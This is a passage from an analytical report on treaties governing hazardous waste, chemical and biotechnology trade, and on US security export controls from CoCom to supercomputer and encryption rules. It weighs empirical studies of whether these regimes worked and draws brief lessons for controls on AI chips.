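| Cartagena (2000), modified organisms | A new organism meant for release into the environment | Within 270 days of the notice | Silence is not consent |
| Minamata (2013), mercury | One export, or all exports under a standing consent | Before the mercury leaves | The mercury stays |

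The Rotterdam Convention made the voluntary 1989 consent procedure for chemicals legally binding. A party that bans or severely restricts a chemical must tell the secretariat within 90 days. Once parties from at least two regions of the world have sent such notices, a committee of government-appointed experts reviews the evidence and may recommend adding the chemical to a common list, Annex III. Developing countries can also propose a pesticide that is causing harm under the conditions in which their farmers use it. If the parties agree to the listing, the same steps follow as in the voluntary procedure. Each government receives a summary of the risks and gives a standing answer on future imports. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months, and exporting parties must now by law make their companies respect them.

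Giving one answer for each chemical spares a small ministry from examining hundreds of notices and lets a manufacturer know in advance where it can sell. But it is imprecise, because the same answer applies to a careful laboratory and to a shop that sells pesticide in plastic bags. The Rotterdam Convention also guards against governments using refusals to protect local producers. A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and forbid its own companies to make it for the home market (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals*, 2020).

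If a government fails to answer, then for one year exporting parties must not send it the chemical unless it has registered the chemical, has used or imported it before without banning it, or has expressly agreed. After that year, these limits lapse. A country that bans a chemical outside the common list at home but still exports it must notify each importing party before the first shipment and then once every calendar year. Congress imposed a similar requirement on American exporters in 1978.

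#### The blocked listing of chrysotile

Adding a chemical to Annex III requires consensus, so a single party can block it. The best-known case is chrysotile, or white asbestos, which causes cancer but is still used in pipes and roofing in many developing countries. In 2006 the parties agreed that it met all the criteria for listing, but Canada, Russia, India and four other countries blocked the decision, and opponents have blocked it at every meeting since. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* quotes a scientist who called an earlier failure to list it "the tyranny of the minority". *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, lists the opponents in 2023 as Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan. Six parties objected again in May 2025.

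A listing would have required exporting governments to enforce other countries' refusals of chrysotile. It would not have banned the trade, and the six could still have bought and sold chrysotile with any country willing to accept it. At present, a country that does not want chrysotile can prohibit it by law but has to stop it at its own border. That country has more help against asbestos waste, because Basel has listed asbestos dust and fibres in Annex I since 1989. Exporters therefore need consent to ship asbestos as waste, though not to ship it for installation.

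In May 2025 the parties added two pesticides to the list and failed to agree on eight other products, including the weedkiller paraquat, which five Latin American countries opposed listing. Several developing countries argued that listing a product does more than trigger the consent rules, because private bodies that certify farm produce may treat Annex III as a list of pesticides to ban. Observers replied that the main certifiers had already classed the proposed chemicals as hazardous, which suggests that blocking a listing does little to keep markets for certified produce open.

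In 2023, supporters tried to get round the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The consent procedure would have applied among the countries that ratified the annex. The proposal fell narrowly short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Basel is more flexible because its parties can amend its waste lists by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus, and a country that objects can opt out within six months.

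#### Modified organisms and mercury

The Cartagena Protocol covers living organisms altered by modern biotechnology, such as seeds for a crop that tolerates a weedkiller. It requires the importing country's consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into that country's environment. The importing government must acknowledge the exporter's notice within 90 days and decide within 270. It bases its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. It may refuse the import when scientists are uncertain how serious the risk is, and may revise its decision if new evidence appears.

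Only the first shipment normally needs to go through this procedure, because seeds can reproduce, and once a crop is growing in the country, refusing later shipments would do little to contain it. But the protocol applies a lighter rule to grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. A party that approves a modified crop for these uses posts its decision to a shared database within 15 days, and other countries apply whatever import rules they have. A farmer who plants some of that grain can therefore release an organism that never went through the full procedure. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large growers of modified crops, have not joined the protocol. Unlike Basel, the protocol allows trade with them if the trade is consistent with its aims.

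Mercury was among the chemicals the Rotterdam parties failed to list in 2025. Argentina, Kyrgyzstan and Russia opposed the listing, and delegates disagreed about whether the Minamata Convention already controlled the trade well enough. Under Minamata, a party may export mercury only with the importing country's written consent. That country can consent case by case, or it can file a standing consent with the secretariat for any exporting party to rely on.

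Minamata also limits what a government can consent to, because the mercury must go to a use the convention allows or into safe temporary storage. For example, the convention set 2020 as the end date for making mercury thermometers, so a party without an exemption cannot approve an import for that purpose. In this respect, Minamata is closer than Basel to a control on how a buyer uses a computer chip. A country outside Minamata can also buy mercury, but it must certify that it has measures to protect health and the environment and that the mercury will go only to a permitted use or storage. The exporting state must then judge whether the certification is credible.

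## From consent to prohibition, 1991 to 2026, and what the waste rules achieved

African governments had wanted the Basel Convention to ban hazardous-waste exports to poorer countries. When the 1989 conference required only consent, their delegations walked out without signing. They feared that a consent rule would make the trade respectable without making it safe. On the eve of the vote, Gianfranco Ambrosini, who had arranged a shipment of Italian waste to Djibouti, told Swiss television that collecting a few signatures was the least of his usual difficulties. *The Basel Treaty's Ban on Hazardous Waste Exports* (Puckett, 2000) recounts the remark. Puckett had run Greenpeace's campaign against the waste trade and by 2000 coordinated the Basel Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups that campaigns for a full ban.

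In January 1991 African governments adopted their own convention in Bamako, the capital of Mali. The Bamako Convention prohibits imports of hazardous waste from countries outside the convention and makes them a crime, but waste may still move between the parties with consent. It also covers radioactive waste and chemicals that their country of manufacture has banned or refused to register.

An import ban leaves enforcement to the importing country, which may have nobody at its ports who can tell used solvent from fertiliser. Yang (2020), in *Trade for the Environment*, counts 25 parties to the Bamako Convention, 16 of them on the UN's list of least developed countries, and describes its implementation as weak. Campaigners and developing countries therefore wanted the exporting states to enforce a prohibition as well. They already had a model in the Lomé IV agreement of 1989, in which the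 European Community and African, Caribbean and Pacific states agreed to ban the waste trade between them.

### The export ban of 1994 and 1995

In March 1994 the 64 states then party to the Basel Convention decided unanimously to end hazardous-waste exports from OECD members to all other countries. The developing countries and the European Union pushed the decision through over objections from the United States, Canada and Australia. Exports for disposal were to stop at once, and exports for recycling by the end of 1997.

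*Banning Waste Exports*, published the same year, predicted that the decision would change little, because most exported waste already went from one industrialised country to another. Some of the rest was hard to object to. For example, most of the American waste that Mexico accepted went to one zinc plant that Mexico's environmental agency had licensed and inspected.

It was also unclear whether a decision at a meeting could bind governments that had ratified the treaty without a ban. In 1995 the parties therefore adopted the ban again as an amendment. The Ban Amendment applies to the countries in a new Annex VII, which lists the members of the OECD and the EU, plus Liechtenstein. For governments that have ratified the amendment, the rules for hazardous waste are as follows.

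| Waste from | To an Annex VII country | To any other country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Annex VII country | Allowed with consent | Forbidden |
| Any other country | Allowed with consent | Allowed with consent |

Germany may not send used solvent to Kenya, even if the Kenyan government wants it and has an excellent plant to handle it. Kenya may send solvent to Germany, and India may send it to Bangladesh. Because Annex VII defines its group by membership, a country can enter the group, as Costa Rica did when it joined the OECD in 2021. The ban does not cover the household and other wastes in Annex II, which stay under the consent procedure.

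### How many ratifications were enough?

Under the Basel Convention, an amendment takes effect after three quarters of the parties "who accepted" it have ratified. Governments disagreed for years about which parties this meant. In 2000 Puckett put the target at 62 ratifications, of which the amendment had 22. That figure assumed a fixed group of countries from the time of adoption. The other reading counted all parties at the time of counting, so the target would rise as more countries joined. *Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson 2013), an economic study of the treaty, gives the membership in 2011 as 175, which would have raised the target to 132.

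In Cartagena, Colombia, in 2011, the parties agreed to count ratifications only from countries that had belonged to the convention when the amendment was adopted in 1995. Croatia supplied the last ratification needed in September 2019, and the Ban Amendment took effect on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years after its adoption.

The delay mattered less in Europe than elsewhere, because the EU had put the ban into its own law from 1998. The amendment still binds only the countries that ratify it, and Canada, Japan and Australia had not done so when it took effect. Yang adds Brazil, India, Thailand and Russia, and suggests that some of these industrialising countries stayed out because their manufacturers wanted the metal in other countries' waste.

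### China closes its market

In July 2017 the Chinese government announced that it would ban imports of plastic waste, unsorted paper and several other materials by the end of the year. It needed no treaty amendment. China had been buying waste as a raw material since the 1980s, and in 2016 it took 48.9 million tons, including more than 45 percent of the world's traded plastic and paper waste. The shipments often contained dirty and unusable material. For waste that remained legal to import, the government proposed a contamination limit of 0.5 percent, down from the 1.5 percent it had enforced in 2013. By 2021 it had banned all imports of solid waste.

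Thakur, in *Global Impact of a Unilateral Waste Trade Regulation*, estimates the ban's effect by comparing trade in the affected materials with trade in rubber and leather waste, which the ban did not cover. Trade in the affected materials fell by about 20 percent worldwide, and China's imports had dropped by 54 to 64 percent by 2020. Imports by low-income countries fell by 24 to 29 percent in 2017, but by 2020 they had risen by 39 to 56 percent. Because the comparison uses a single unaffected group of materials, anything unusual in the rubber and leather trade would distort the estimates, though the fall in China's imports was too large to be explained that way.

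The rebound fits what port officials in Asia found. *Clearly Hazardous, Obscurely Regulated* (Khan 2020) reports that they seized large quantities of hazardous waste from Australia, North America and the EU, falsely labelled as recyclable plastic. In May 2019 Malaysia announced that it expected to send back 3,000 tons in 60 containers. Thailand and India introduced their own import bans. China could shrink the whole market because it had been buying nearly half of some materials, whereas a smaller importer that closes its ports to waste mostly diverts the shipments to neighbouring countries.

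### Plastic and electronic waste

The Basel Convention used to presume that solid plastic waste was harmless, so customs officers who saw the tariff code for plastic scrap on a shipping document had little reason to open the container. In 2019 the parties reversed this presumption for most mixed and dirty plastic, which has needed the importing country's consent since January 2021. Exporters can still ship plastic for recycling without consent if it is "almost free from contamination" and consists "almost exclusively" of one polymer. The parties did not say how much contamination "almost" allows. As Khan points out, each country may decide that for itself, so a bale that counts as an ordinary commodity in one country can be controlled waste in another.

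The United States objected at the OECD to applying the new rules to trade among its members, arguing that all of them could manage waste soundly. Khan replies that many American recycling programmes had depended on buyers outside the OECD and collapsed when those buyers disappeared.

In June 2022 the parties agreed to a proposal from Ghana and Switzerland to require consent for all electronic waste, with effect from January 2025. Used circuit boards and cables may be classed as non-hazardous and still give off poisonous fumes when workers burn them to reach the metal. *Basel Convention tightens controls on global WEEE trade*, from the recycling news site Letsrecycle, reports campaigners' main objection, which is that exporters can avoid the rules by claiming that equipment is going abroad for repair, in which case it may not count as waste. At the meeting, 22 developing countries asked for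 more work on this point. A broken laptop looks the same whether its buyer plans to repair it or burn it, so enforcement depends largely on checking what happens to it afterwards.

The EU has gone further than requiring consent. In 2021 it banned exports of dirty and hard-to-recycle plastic to countries outside the OECD. Its 2024 regulation on waste shipments extends the ban to clean plastic from 21 November 2026. From May 2029 an importing country may ask the EU to lift the ban for its own imports, if it can show that it manages the waste properly.

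### Did the treaties reduce the trade?

The total tonnage of traded waste does not show whether the Basel Convention reduced shipments, because nearly all trade was growing. Kellenberg and Levinson report that countries shipped 45 million tons of waste in 1992, when the convention took effect, and 221 million in 2008. The treaty could have slowed that growth considerably without stopping it. To measure its effect, a researcher has to estimate how much waste countries would have shipped without it.

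Kellenberg and Levinson used customs records for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. They picked out 60 tariff codes for waste, scrap, slag, residue and ash, and added up the tons that each country sent to each other country every year. Their method was a gravity model, which economists use to predict trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In its strictest form, leaving out some of the control variables, the model is:

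ln Xᵢⱼₜ = aᵢₜ + bⱼₜ + cᵢⱼ + βDᵢⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

X is the tonnage that country i sends to country j in year t. The term a accounts for everything about the exporter that year, such as a recession, and b does the same for the importer. The term c accounts for permanent features of the pair, such as distance or a shared language. D is 1 if the exporter is an Annex VII country that has ratified the Ban Amendment and the importer is outside Annex VII, and 0 otherwise. ε is the unexplained variation. The number of interest is β. If it is −0.4, for example, trade is lower by about a third, because e⁻⁰·⁴ is about 0.67.

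The statistical controls matter because countries chose when to join. A government whose waste exports were already falling would give up little by ratifying, while one alarmed by rising imports had a strong reason to ratify. Simple comparisons can't separate the treaty's effect from these motives. In the raw figures, average shipments from Annex VII countries more than tripled after a poorer importer ratified the ban, but this doesn't show that ratifying attracted waste.

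Without the pair term c, the model estimates that exporters that ratified the ban sent about 33 percent less waste to poorer countries. When Kellenberg and Levinson add c, which compares each pair of countries with its own past, β shrinks to −0.167 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. They find no effect of the original convention either, and no sign that ratifying countries evaded the ban by routing waste through rich countries outside it.

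One result does suggest that the ban had an effect. For the 20 tariff codes that best matched Basel's own list of hazardous wastes, shipments from Annex VII countries were 44 percent lower after the poorer importer had ratified the ban. Kellenberg and Levinson interpret this as importing countries protecting themselves, and ask why those countries needed a treaty to do so. One possible reason is that Basel obliges exporting parties to respect an import ban once they have been notified of it, which helps a country that cannot inspect every container.

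For the same 20 codes, trade between two countries was also 48 percent higher once both had joined the original convention. The convention normally bars parties from trading with non-parties, so a pair could resume trading when the second country joined. A consent treaty is meant to allow such trade, so a fall in tonnage is a poor test of its success.

The data have two weaknesses. Tariff codes classify waste by product, while Basel defines hazard by what the waste contains. A crushed car falls under the code for scrap iron whether or not someone has drained its oil and antifreeze. The correlation between the 60-code measure and the tonnages that governments reported under Basel was only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The records also end eleven years before the Ban Amendment took legal effect in 2019, so they can show whether countries that ratified early changed their behaviour,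 but not what the ban has done since it took effect.

### Chemicals under Rotterdam and Stockholm

Chemicals are easier to study because the treaties name them. *Are International Environmental Policies Effective?* (Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2018) uses trade between 88 countries from 1995 to 2012 to examine two treaties, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and the Stockholm Convention of 2001. The Stockholm Convention requires its parties to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that build up in living things and travel long distances.

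Governments used their right to refuse. Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso counted 120 government responses on imports of the pesticide aldrin since 1993, 113 of them refusals. To test whether trade fell, the two economists tracked each product separately between each pair of countries. Kellenberg and Levinson had added all kinds of waste together, which could hide a fall in one of them.

Exports of the Rotterdam chemicals from OECD to non-OECD countries were about 7 percent lower after the exporting country ratified. Exports of the Stockholm chemicals fell when the importing country ratified. Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso report a drop of about 16 percent, although the formula they used for Rotterdam would give 14.5 percent. They attribute the larger effect to Stockholm's stricter rules.

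| Who ratified | What they traded | Estimated change, richer to poorer countries | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exporter, Ban Amendment | 60 kinds of waste | About 15 percent less, but statistically indistinguishable from no change | Kellenberg and Levinson |
| Importer, Ban Amendment | 20 most hazardous kinds | 44 percent less | Kellenberg and Levinson |
| Exporter, Rotterdam | Listed chemicals | 7 percent less | Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso |
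| Importer, Stockholm | Persistent organic pollutants | 14.5 to 16 percent less | Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Ban Amendment estimate that Kellenberg and Levinson dismiss is about as large as the Stockholm estimate that Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso count as a success. The Stockholm estimate is more precise, but both it and the Rotterdam estimate only just pass the usual statistical test, with margins of error that run from almost nothing to 27 percent for Stockholm and 13 percent for Rotterdam. Oddly, only the exporter's ratification seems to matter under one treaty and only the importer's under the other.

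However, Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso may have missed some of the success. They measured changes only in trade that continued, so they would not have counted a shipment route that closed altogether as a reduction. They also had only eight years of data after the treaties took effect in 2004. For chemicals, the treaties most likely led to a modest reduction. For waste, the evidence does not show whether the ban had a small effect on exporters or none.

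### American exports and California

Ji, Wang and Zhang's *Regulatory Impacts on US Hazardous Waste Exports* tracks American exports from 2002 to 2023 under the 20 tariff codes for hazardous waste used by Kellenberg and Levinson. Most of the waste went to OECD members and countries with US trade agreements, and much of it was lead scrap and spent batteries. Exports rose steeply after 2018 and fell in 2022.

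Ji and colleagues conclude that international treaties had little effect and that California's rules mattered more. In 2015 California tightened the permit requirements for hazardous-waste plants and raised the penalties for violations. It had 118 permitted plants that year, 89 of them operating, and by 2022 about 75 were operating. The state's waste exports rose to roughly 147,000 tons in 2021. If plants closed because of the stricter law, California repeated on a small scale the pattern that started the waste trade in the 1980s, when stricter domestic rules made foreign disposal attractive.

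The timing fits, but Ji and colleagues compare trends without testing what California would have exported without the new rules. They also wrongly suggest that the Ban Amendment has barred American exports to non-OECD countries since 2019. The United States has ratified neither the amendment nor the convention. Their data cover mainly OECD members, trade-agreement partners and a few large Asian buyers, so a shift in exports towards most of Africa would not show up.

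### Shipments outside the records

Official records give almost no idea of the illegal trade. In the Basel database for 2001 to 2012, Yang found only four least developed countries that had traded any hazardous waste, mostly as exporters. Yang thinks more waste probably crossed the borders of the poorest African and Asian countries unrecorded than the database shows, but gives no estimate. Greenpeace reportedly uncovered 693 proposals to send waste to developing countries between 1989 and March 1994. *Banning Waste Exports* objects that the figure does not show how many led to a shipment. Brokers abandoned a 1991 scheme to dump hundreds of thousands of tons in Somalia, for example, after it became public.

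The number of seizures is a poor guide too, because it depends on how hard officials look, as it does for smuggled chips. In Canada, exporters of ordinary goods need only declare them 48 hours before loading. Khan cites a 2015 audit in which the border agency admitted that it had not examined a third of the shipments it had marked as high-risk. One load of household waste and unrecyclable plastic left Montreal for India under a false label, and Belgian officials found it during a random inspection in Antwerp.

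### The dispute over a ban between rich and poor

Yang argues that the Ban Amendment draws the line between countries in the wrong place. About 87 percent of the hazardous-waste trade that governments reported under the Basel Convention took place between industrialised countries, whose imports quadrupled from 2.95 million tons in 1998 to 11.8 million in 2011. About 70 percent of the waste traded went for recycling. In the 1980s brokers illegally shipped German waste to poor countries, but Germany has since built a waste-treatment industry and now imports more hazardous waste than it exports. In Yang's view, waste often has to travel to reach a plant that can treat it properly.

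Yang also separates the newly industrialising countries from the poorest ones. The industrialising group raised its reported imports from 1.09 to 1.84 million tons over the same period, mainly to recover metals such as lead and copper for its factories. South Africa took in 31,658 tons from seven African countries in 2017, some of which probably lacked plants of their own. The least developed countries want little of this trade and have few means of stopping it. The Ban Amendment treats both groups alike and does not stop an industrialising country from sending its own waste to a poorer one. Yang would rather encourage capable countries to import waste and help vulnerable ones build up their inspection and treatment.

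Puckett had answered much of this in 2000. He accepted that the line between OECD members and everyone else was imperfect, but thought it rightly put the burden on the countries that produced most of the waste and had the most money to deal with it. He also doubted that recycling usually benefited poor countries, given the illness and pollution it caused. His example was shipbreaking, which the convention largely failed to control. Nearly the whole industry had moved to beaches in South Asia in about twenty years. At Alang in India, 40,000 people took ships apart by hand. He cites an estimate that a quarter of such workers would develop cancer from the asbestos alone.

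As the shipbreaking case shows, an import can be profitable for the recycling company and welcome to its government while harming the workers' health. Yang's account leaves this out. Rising imports show that someone wants them, but not that the people nearby would agree to them. Yang does acknowledge that much electronic recycling is dirty, and hopes that the countries doing it will adopt better methods.

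Puckett's claim that the ban was already a "stunning success" is weaker. He said Greenpeace's lists of waste schemes had filled volumes the size of a telephone book in the early 1990s, while the schemes since 1994 barely filled three pages. But *Banning Waste Exports* notes that Greenpeace had not compiled a complete inventory since 1990, so the later lists may be short partly because fewer people were looking for them.

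His better argument is about enforcement. An official applying the ban needs to know what the waste is and where it is going. Yang's approach also requires the official to judge whether a distant plant will handle the waste safely, and the exporter has every reason to say that it will. A ban will block exports to some good recycling plants, but it is much harder for exporters to get around with assurances about safety. Yang has the better case for countries with working inspectorates, while the ban is safer for countries without them. The EU's plan to reopen its plastic trade to countries that can prove sound management is similar to Yang's approach.

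### Tons and harm

Most of the figures so far measure tons, but some waste does far more damage per ton than other waste. A million tons of old batteries might harm nobody if a well-run smelter processes them. In 2006 a ship from Amsterdam unloaded chemical waste at Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, a cargo that would be too small to see on a chart of the world's waste trade. A local contractor disposed of it improperly, and by Yang's account 17 people died and more than 30,000 were injured.

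Thakur estimates that China's import ban prevented 83 to 375 million dollars of harm to low-income countries by 2020. He multiplies the change in tonnage by an external cost of 4 to 18 dollars a ton, but other researchers have put the cost of plastic waste as high as 1,000 dollars a ton. A flat cost per ton also assumes that waste does the same damage in a lined landfill as in an open fire, although that difference in damage is the reason for regulating the trade.

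A country that stops exporting waste still has to put it somewhere. After China closed its market, some American recycling plants stockpiled material or sent it to landfill. This may well have been an improvement, since American landfills have liners and inspectors, but customs data show only that the waste stayed in the country. To find out whether people were better off, researchers would have to measure pollutants in the air, the water and residents' blood near the plants in both countries.

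## Security export controls before AI, 1949 to 2021

In November 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to stop the Soviet bloc, and soon China, from buying goods of military value. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the allies could not match the communist countries' troop numbers, so they chose to rely on better technology. They therefore had to restrict exports of civilian goods with military uses as well as weapons.

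### CoCom: an agreed list without a treaty

CoCom was not based on a treaty. In *COCOM*, a paper released in 2008, the CIA described it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing under international law. Members set rules by unanimous agreement and applied them through their own export laws. They kept their lists and meetings secret. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), reported a view that publicity might have forced some members to withdraw.

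The members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which included jet engines and computers. It grew from 86 embargoed items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 149 by 1976. A member could sell an embargoed item to a communist country only if all the others agreed to an exception, and delegates met in Paris every week to consider requests. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, they rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Companies seldom apply for permission they expect to be refused, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the controls were weak.

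In its early years CoCom depended on American money. US aid to Western Europe in 1949 was $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, and from the early 1950s Congress threatened to cut off allies that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did. As aid shrank, the allies stayed because they found the arrangement useful, though they complained that Washington took too long to decide and had stricter rules of its own. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm got the contract.

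### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, and its members established the Wassenaar Arrangement on 12 July 1996, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. The new body included Russia and no longer had an official enemy. Its members still agree on common lists by consensus, which lets any member block a change, but they no longer review one another's exports, so none can block another's sale. Members report some of the licences they refuse, but another member may still approve the same sale.

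The lists are slow to change because members must agree by consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note accusations that Russia has blocked updates. Governments can also be slow to update their own rules after members agree. The United States took a year to adopt changes to the computer controls that members had agreed in December 2002 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). China has never been a member.

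### How a US licence decision works

In the United States, the exporter must work out whether a shipment needs a licence by answering five questions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Suppose that in November 2003 an American company wanted to sell a computer to a Chinese university for weather research. The computer was rated at 100,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the measure of computing power the regulations then used.

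| Question | How the exporter answers it | The computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the item subject to the EAR? | Most American goods are, though weapons usually need a State Department licence instead | Yes |
| How is it classified? | Compare its specifications with the Commerce Control List | Listed, because it exceeds 28,000 MTOPS |
| Where is it going? | Check the rules for that country, then any exceptions | China needs a licence, but an exception covers computers up to 190,000 MTOPS |
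| Who will receive it? | Check the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission | The university is not listed |
| What will they use it for? | Ask the buyer and look for signs of a false answer | Weather research, so no licence |

A different answer to either of the last two questions could have changed the result. The exporter would have needed a licence, even for a much weaker computer, if it knew or had reason to know that the buyer would use the machine to develop nuclear weapons. Rules that depend on the use and apply regardless of destination are called end-use controls. The Commerce Department could also require a licence for a particular sale by informing the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. Officials call a written notice of this requirement an is-informed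 letter. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates this power to a 1990 initiative against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China, called a deemed export.

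If a sale needs a licence, the Commerce Department consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. It can then approve the sale with conditions. For powerful computers, the conditions included rules on who could use them.

### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. Weapons designers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions, so in 1984 the United States and Japan, the leading makers, agreed on safeguards for exports to other countries. Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s. There were few supercomputers, they were hard to hide, and they needed constant support from the manufacturer.

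Ordinary computers then caught up with the supercomputers that export controls covered. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1999 American companies expected to start selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS within months, according to a government review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

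The United States therefore had to keep raising its licensing threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 and 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000, and GAO (2002) reports that it rose to 190,000 in January 2002. It had increased 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

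Each increase in the threshold removed checks on machines that had worried officials shortly before. Officials had refused to allow the export of a Cray supercomputer to a closed Israeli site because American inspectors would not be able to enter. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the government reversed the refusal once the threshold reached 7,000 MTOPS, because the machine no longer needed a security plan, although the site was still closed.

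The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. The government left much of the screening to exporters, whose reports GAO found incomplete. In 1997 it emerged that American machines had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling powerful computers to certain countries. If another department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The notice requirement lasted until March 2001.

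Buyers could also get round a limit on individual machines by linking smaller computers into a cluster. GAO reported in December 2000 that engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, well over the limit of 28,000, and called the control system ineffective. But staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. GAO did not show how much weapons work anyone did on such clusters.

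How far this lesson applies to AI depends on how easy the parts are to buy. Clusters in the 1990s used processors that shops sold by the million, so no realistic threshold could have kept them from a determined government. Today's AI clusters need specialised chips from very few suppliers, and since October 2022 US rules have rated the chips themselves by their total processing performance (TPP). Linking weaker chips is still possible, but buying enough of them is harder than it was in the 1990s.

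### India's Cray

India asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the United States considered that model too powerful. In October 1987, after a year of deadlock reported by The Christian Science Monitor, the United States agreed to sell India the single-processor XMP-14 for about $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* described this as the first American sale of such a computer to a non-Western country with close Soviet ties.

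*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the Cray computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994. A US-appointed gatekeeper monitored who came in and what they ran. Geospatial World reports that these controls ruled out using the Cray to process radar images from India's space agency, whose own computer needed 12 to 18 hours to process a single image taken from an aircraft. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had also turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray Research cited this as proof that the safeguards worked, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993).

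A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials spent two years arguing over safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent a similar sum developing a supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though less powerful than Cray's best. India sold Params abroad for about $350,000, including to two research institutes in Russia. It could also use Params in its nuclear programme without American permission.

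Cray's trade director blamed the US government for creating a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the outcome vindicated the policy, arguing that the United States should not supply a better tool just because India could make a weaker one. He has a point, since a rating based on 256 processors overstates a machine's performance on problems that are hard to divide. But the United States also lost the ability it had at the weather centre to see what Indian scientists were computing. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, long before it had a supercomputer, and the case cannot establish whether the restrictions slowed its nuclear programme.

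The US government later set out such conditions in a standard form called a security safeguard plan, which the buyer signed. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* forbids weapons work, and forbids resale or upgrades without permission. The buyer has to guard the computer around the clock, check what programs people run, keep two years of usage logs and admit US inspectors at short notice. Nobody may run programs on it remotely unless the US government agrees. Most commercial buyers had to sign only a certification, and officials reserved the fuller terms for riskier cases.

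The plan is a forerunner of the conditions on AI data centres abroad. It covered remote access long before the rule of November 2026, but it bound only the buyer of a licensed machine. Someone who bought a computer in a country that needed no licence could rent out time on it without following such a plan. In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required these plans for the most powerful computers going to certain countries.

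### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. The government restricted exports because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possible numbers, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number a codebreaker may have to try. In the 1990s companies could easily get permission to export 40-bit software, so Netscape offered a web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, cracked a message from the export version in eight days using about 120 computers.

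Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export restrictions. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The restrictions did not cover printed books, so supporters of PGP printed the code of a later version, took the books to Europe and scanned them.

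President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996. For two years the government allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the company promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The following year, a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

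From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption products of any strength to most countries after one technical review. Programmers could publish source code once they had told the government where to find it. The Export Administration Regulations' *EAR Table of Contents* (2020) still lists a technical questionnaire and a self-classification report for encryption products, but in most cases exporters now had to give the government information rather than get its consent.

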